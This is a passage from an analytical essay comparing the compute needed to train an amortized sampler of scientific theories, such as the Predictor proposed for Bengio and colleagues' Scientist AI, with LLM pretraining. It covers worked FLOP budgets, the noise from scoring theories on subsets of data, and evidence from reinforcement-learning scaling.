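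A sampler has no tokens to start from. The network first generates a candidate, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The trainer evaluates R, and then the network learns from the candidate at the usual 6 FLOP. If a candidate is L tokens long and one density evaluation takes c FLOP, the total is

C = U · B · ( 2·N·L + k·c + 6·N·L ),

where U is the number of updates, B the number of candidates per update and k the number of density evaluations per candidate. Trajectory balance needs one evaluation per candidate, while iDEM might use 100.

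A developer can estimate everything inside the brackets before training starts. U is much harder to estimate, because training has to continue until the network has found and fitted all the important modes. In pretraining, every large batch already contains the modes in roughly the right proportions, so the updates only have to fit them.

### A worked budget

Training a network with 10⁹ parameters on 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and covers 20 million sequences of 1,000 tokens.

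Now suppose the same network writes theories that are also 1,000 tokens long. The trainer scores each theory against a million records of observations, and checking one record takes 10⁹ FLOP. The table shows the compute for one text or theory and how many the same budget allows. The last column is for a trainer who scores each theory against only 1,000 of the records.

| | Text | Theory, all records | Theory, 1,000 records |
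| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating | – | 2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Scoring | – | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² |
| Learning | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² |
| Total | 6 × 10¹² | 1.008 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹² |
| Number for 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 20 million | 120,000 | 13 million |

When all the records are used, one scored theory takes as much compute as training on 168,000 tokens of text. That compute yields a single score for the theory, whereas the text supplies a correct answer for every token.

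The result depends heavily on the assumed 10⁹ FLOP per record. If a theory is an equation that a program can check with 1,000 operations per record, scoring takes almost no compute and the budget covers 15 million theories. But if a network of the same size must estimate how well the theory predicts a record of 100 tokens, each record takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the budget covers only 600. The figure of 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP may be closer to what Scientist AI would need, since Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate the likelihoods at scale.

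The trainer can also keep scored theories in a buffer and train on each one many times. At 100 passes per theory, the budget allows about 75,000 theories and 7.5 million rounds of learning. But 75,000 theories contain only 75 million tokens, and a network with a billion parameters could memorize their scores without getting better at predicting the scores of new ones. A shortage of scored theories would then limit the sampler much as a shortage of text limits a language model.

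### Scoring theories on part of the data

A language model learns from a small part of its data at each step, and a trainer could try the same with the likelihood. If the records are independent given the theory, the log-likelihood is a sum over them. The trainer can estimate this sum by picking 1,000 of the million records at random, adding up their log-likelihoods and multiplying by 1,000. The estimate is right on average.

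The individual estimates are very noisy, though. Suppose the log-likelihoods of single records have a standard deviation of 1 nat. The sum over 1,000 records then varies by about 32 nats, and multiplying by 1,000 turns this into 32,000 nats. In general the error is about

σ · M / √m,

where M is the number of records, m the much smaller number that the trainer scores, and σ the spread per record. Two equally probable theories could therefore appear to differ in probability by a factor of 10¹³⁰⁰⁰. To bring the error down to 1 nat, the trainer would have to score all but about one of the million records.

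Trajectory balance can still use such scores. Its gradient is

2 · ( log Z′ + log q(x) − log R(x) ) · ∇ log q(x),

and log R(x) enters it only as a term in a sum, so errors in both directions cancel on average. Suppose the bracket should be 1, but the estimated log score is too high or too low by 2, with equal probability. The bracket is then −1 or 3, which still averages 1. The average squared loss rises from 1 to 5, but the extra 4 doesn't depend on the network, so the best network stays the same. The gradient of the reverse KL is unbiased for the same reason.

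Importance weights don't have this property, because they contain R itself and not its logarithm. In the example, the errors multiply the weight by e² or e⁻², which averages 3.8 instead of 1. For errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average factor is e^(s²/2). This factor cancels when the statistician normalizes the weights only if s is the same for every theory. A theory with s = 2 gets on average 4.5 times too much weight relative to one with s = 1. With errors of 32,000 nats, the theory with the most favorable error in any batch would get practically all the weight. The acceptance rule in MCMC has the same weakness, and so does the forward KL version of trajectory balance, since it contains e^(−Δ). Several of the best methods for correcting a sampler's proportions therefore need accurate scores.

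An unbiased gradient can also be too noisy to be useful. If the trainer spends the whole budget on 13 million theories with 1,000 random records each, even log Z′, which every score helps determine, remains uncertain by about 9 nats. The difference between the average scores of two equally large families of theories would be uncertain by about 17 nats, a factor of more than 10 million in probability.

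Scoring competing theories on the same records makes the comparison more accurate, because a record that every theory predicts badly lowers all their scores equally. If the difference between two theories' log-likelihoods varies across records with a spread of only 0.01 nats, the error in comparing them falls to about 320 nats. But if the trainer keeps the theories with the highest estimated scores in its buffer, it favors those whose records happened to raise their scores, and the errors no longer cancel.

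Small subsets are better for ruling theories out. A theory that scores 0.1 nats per record worse than the best known one is 100,000 nats behind in total. That is about three times the error of an estimate from 1,000 records, so 1,000 records are usually enough to reject it. If the trainer scores only the most promising 1% of theories on all the records, the budget covers about 6 million candidates. The trainer still needs full scores to compare the surviving theories, because a difference of a few nats in total can decide which one dominates the posterior.

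All this concerns errors that change from one random subset to the next. If a neural network estimates the likelihood and its estimates are consistently too low for a certain kind of theory, drawing new records doesn't correct the error.

### Three meanings of equal cost

In the worked budget, a sampler update takes 1.5 times as much compute per sequence as a language model update with 1,000 records per theory, and 168 times as much with all the records. The comparison depends mainly on whether scoring a candidate takes more compute than generating and learning from it.

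They could also mean the compute needed to answer a question once training is over. Two networks of the same size need the same 2 FLOP per parameter per token, however they were trained, and amortized inference is meant to make this most of the compute an answer takes. Bengio and colleagues plan to have Scientist AI generate explanations before it answers hard questions, which takes longer. Reading a question of 100 tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP with the network above, and writing 16 explanations of 500 tokens each takes 80 times as much. But current reasoning models also write long chains of thought before they answer, so this wouldn't necessarily put Scientist AI at a disadvantage.

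The most demanding meaning is that both networks get equally close to their own targets with the same compute, including the compute used to search for modes. Without samples from the target, nobody can reliably measure how close the sampler has come.

It is also hard to say what "equally close" should mean, because a good language model can have a larger forward KL than a bad sampler. Suppose a language model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the unavoidable minimum. Its forward KL for a text of 1,000 tokens is then 10 nats, yet a reader might not notice anything wrong with the text. The sampler that missed half of its two-mode target had a forward KL of only about 6 nats, but a posterior that leaves out half of the probability could give dangerously wrong answers.

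### What Scientist AI's developers say about compute

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write of the inference machine that "scaling is only limited by computation, not by data". They mean that its developers can always generate more training examples. This doesn't imply that the two kinds of training take equal compute in any of the three senses. If anything, it makes compute the bottleneck. In the worked budget, the trainer has enough compute to score only 120,000 candidate theories, so an unlimited supply of them is of little use.

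Bengio and colleagues write in the same paper that fully optimizing the objective may require very large computing resources, although more modest resources could give an approximation. The methods have not been tried at the size of the leading language models, and scaling them up is an important focus of their research.

They use the term "computational uncertainty" for error that more compute, rather than more data, would reduce. They propose estimating it and having the system reject actions more readily when the estimate is high. This could work well where the network has found a good theory but got some details wrong, which they consider the easier problem. It is less likely to help with a theory the network has never generated.

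The phrase "the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs" comes from the 2026 paper, in which Bengio and colleagues argue for Claim 4.9. The claim is that any Predictor that approximates its target well could, in principle, reproduce a language model's next-token predictions. The Predictor only estimates how likely statements are to be true, so for every possible next token, they take the statement that the text continues with that token. Together, the probabilities of these statements are the predictions that a language model would make.

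This argument is about what a Predictor can express after training has succeeded. It doesn't include an estimate of the compute needed for training to succeed. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and say they haven't verified empirically that current training procedures meet it.

Even with a perfect Predictor, the trick can take more compute per answer than a language model does. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens computes all the next-token probabilities in one pass, while a Predictor that returns one probability per query would need a query for each token. To draw just one token, it could use about 17 yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining options. A specialized output layer might avoid these extra queries, but the designers would have to add it.

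We can't yet calculate how much compute an update takes, because the paper specifies the training objective only by the properties it should have. But the design adds two kinds of work. The first is contextualization, which rewrites raw text as statements that distinguish facts from claims. If a model of the same size reads the raw text and writes a new version of equal length, contextualization adds about two thirds to the compute for one pass of ordinary training.

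The Explainer could add much more compute. Suppose it writes five 100-token explanations for every 100-token record, and the Predictor learns from the record together with each explanation. If both networks have the same number of parameters, this takes about 12 times as much compute as learning from the record alone. These numbers are illustrative, and the developers could use fewer explanations or a smaller Explainer. An advantage over the design in the worked budget is that the Predictor learns from individual statements, so its trainer may never have to score a complete theory of the world on every record.

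Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior as training continues, but they don't assume any particular speed. Errors of 1/t and 1/log₁₀ t after t units of compute both converge to zero, but reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100 units in the first case and 10¹⁰⁰ in the second. The paper leaves the quantification of computational uncertainty to future work and lists corrections for finite compute among the questions outside its scope, so it can't support a claim that both kinds of training need equal compute for equal accuracy.

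### The case for similar budgets

The two budgets might still turn out to be similar, because a network doesn't have to visit every good theory to learn about it. Bengio and Hu point out that a network that builds solutions in small steps can recombine steps it has seen to reach solutions it has never encountered. If similar mechanisms explain many different observations, finding one good theory also makes it easier to find others.

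In the earlier example of a search in 100 stages, where every stage gave useful clues, about 102,400 draws were enough to find a theory that would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws by blind guessing. Scoring this many theories on a million records takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than the pretraining budget. If each stage adds another hundredth of the data, the early theories are scored on fewer records and the total falls by about half. But this search finds only one good candidate per stage, and a network would probably need more to learn from. Finding a hundred per stage would take about 86 times the pretraining budget if the trainer used all the records at every stage.

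The developers can also reuse the theories they find, because a theory's prior and likelihood don't depend on the questions asked later. In the 2025 design, once the world model has found the leading theories, the inference machine can learn from data simulated with them, and the trainer doesn't need to score any more theories. Suppose the developers find these theories after scoring 12,000 candidates, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Generating 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens of simulated data with a network of the same size then takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training the inference machine on them takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total is about 1.4 times the compute of pretraining.

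Bengio and Hu compare training a sampler to a scientist's schooling, which takes two decades but makes it much faster to answer hard questions afterwards. This is a strong argument against running a new search for every question. It doesn't give the sampler an advantage over a language model, because a language model's training also serves all its later users.

The sampler's advantage may be greatest at very large compute budgets. A language model gains less and less from repeated text, while a sampler can keep training on new simulations. If the real data are enough to identify the leading theories, as Bengio and colleagues expect, there could be a budget above which the sampler would make better use of additional compute.

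These arguments allow for similar budgets only if the search is manageable. The calculation with 12,000 candidates assumes that the leading theories are among them.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Nobody has trained a sampler of theories at the scale of a frontier language model. The closest large-scale case is reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a language model's reasoning after pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes how models such as OpenAI's o3 first learn from a huge amount of human text and then receive feedback on their own solutions to difficult problems. Like a sampler, the model generates its own training examples and receives a score for how good they are.

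The compute formula is the same, except that checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes very little compute. Generating a token and learning from it takes 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 per token in pretraining. A model usually makes many attempts at each problem, which is why the research firm SemiAnalysis calls the method inference-heavy. Generating text also uses hardware less efficiently than reading it, because the model has to produce tokens one after another.

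In 2025 this stage usually used much less compute than pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the reasoning stage typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶.

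The software company Cursor has since disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing site. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources needed for frontier post-training with the situation in pretraining at the beginning of 2023, when pretraining was rapidly becoming less accessible. Training on self-generated examples can therefore use as much compute as pretraining.

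Khatri and colleagues studied how the results depend on compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted the success rate on held-out mathematics problems with the curve

gain = maximum gain / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^b ),

where C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half of the maximum gain, and b determines how quickly it improves. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to plan a large run of self-generated training.

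For a fixed model and set of problems, however, the curve eventually levels off as compute increases, and the maximum gain depends on the training method. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer reduced small mismatches between the probabilities computed during generation and during learning, and raised the estimated final success rate from 52% to 61%. Small experiments with samplers may be an equally poor guide to which methods will work at the scale of a frontier model.

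### How much a score teaches

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel breaks the efficiency of such training into two factors, the number of samples per FLOP and the information in each sample. Both can be low in reinforcement learning. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens before its answer is graded, and if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the average result gives about 0.01 bits of information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks gives about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. He assumes that a task takes more than a million tokens and ends in simple success or failure.

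A density score could carry up to 20 bits if scores range over a million nats and the trainer knows each one to within 1 nat. But in the worked budget, a full score takes as much compute as learning from 168,000 tokens. Even if each token carried only one bit, text would provide about 8,000 times as much information per FLOP. This comparison is crude, because a bit about a typical spelling and a bit about which theory is true aren't equally useful. But it suggests that a sampler would have to get a lot out of each score to learn as quickly as a language model.

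Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues have the model make 16 attempts at each problem and compare each attempt's reward with the average of the 16. If all the attempts fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand, all 16 attempts fail 98% of the time. Developers can choose problems that a pretrained model sometimes solves, but the designers of a Predictor that starts without pretraining can't count on such early successes.

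### Maximizing a reward and matching a distribution

Reinforcement learning usually has a less demanding goal than sampling. A model that maximizes its reward needs to find only one good answer to each problem, whereas a sampler has to find all the good answers and produce them in the right proportions. For the four outcomes with scores 8, 4, 2 and 2, a reward maximizer always chooses A, the outcome with score 8, but a correct sampler chooses it only half the time.

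Adding a bonus for variety closes this gap, at least on paper. If the reward is log R(x) and the bonus is the entropy of the model's output, the model maximizes

average of log R(x) + entropy of q = log Z − KL(q ‖ p).

The expected reward plus the entropy is the ELBO, which is highest when the model matches the target distribution. In the example, always choosing A gives 3 bits of reward and no entropy, while the correct sampler gets 2.25 bits of reward and 1.75 bits of entropy, for the maximum total of 4 bits. A model trained on this objective learns from its own samples by minimizing reverse KL, with the usual risk of mode collapse.

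The large runs give little evidence about this problem, because their developers had different aims. Khatri and colleagues started from an algorithm without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's distribution, although they used a technique that keeps the outputs from becoming too similar. They measured the average success rate over 16 attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem in ten ways can have the same success rate as one that always repeats one of them, so the study's scaling curve doesn't show how much compute it would take to keep all ten.
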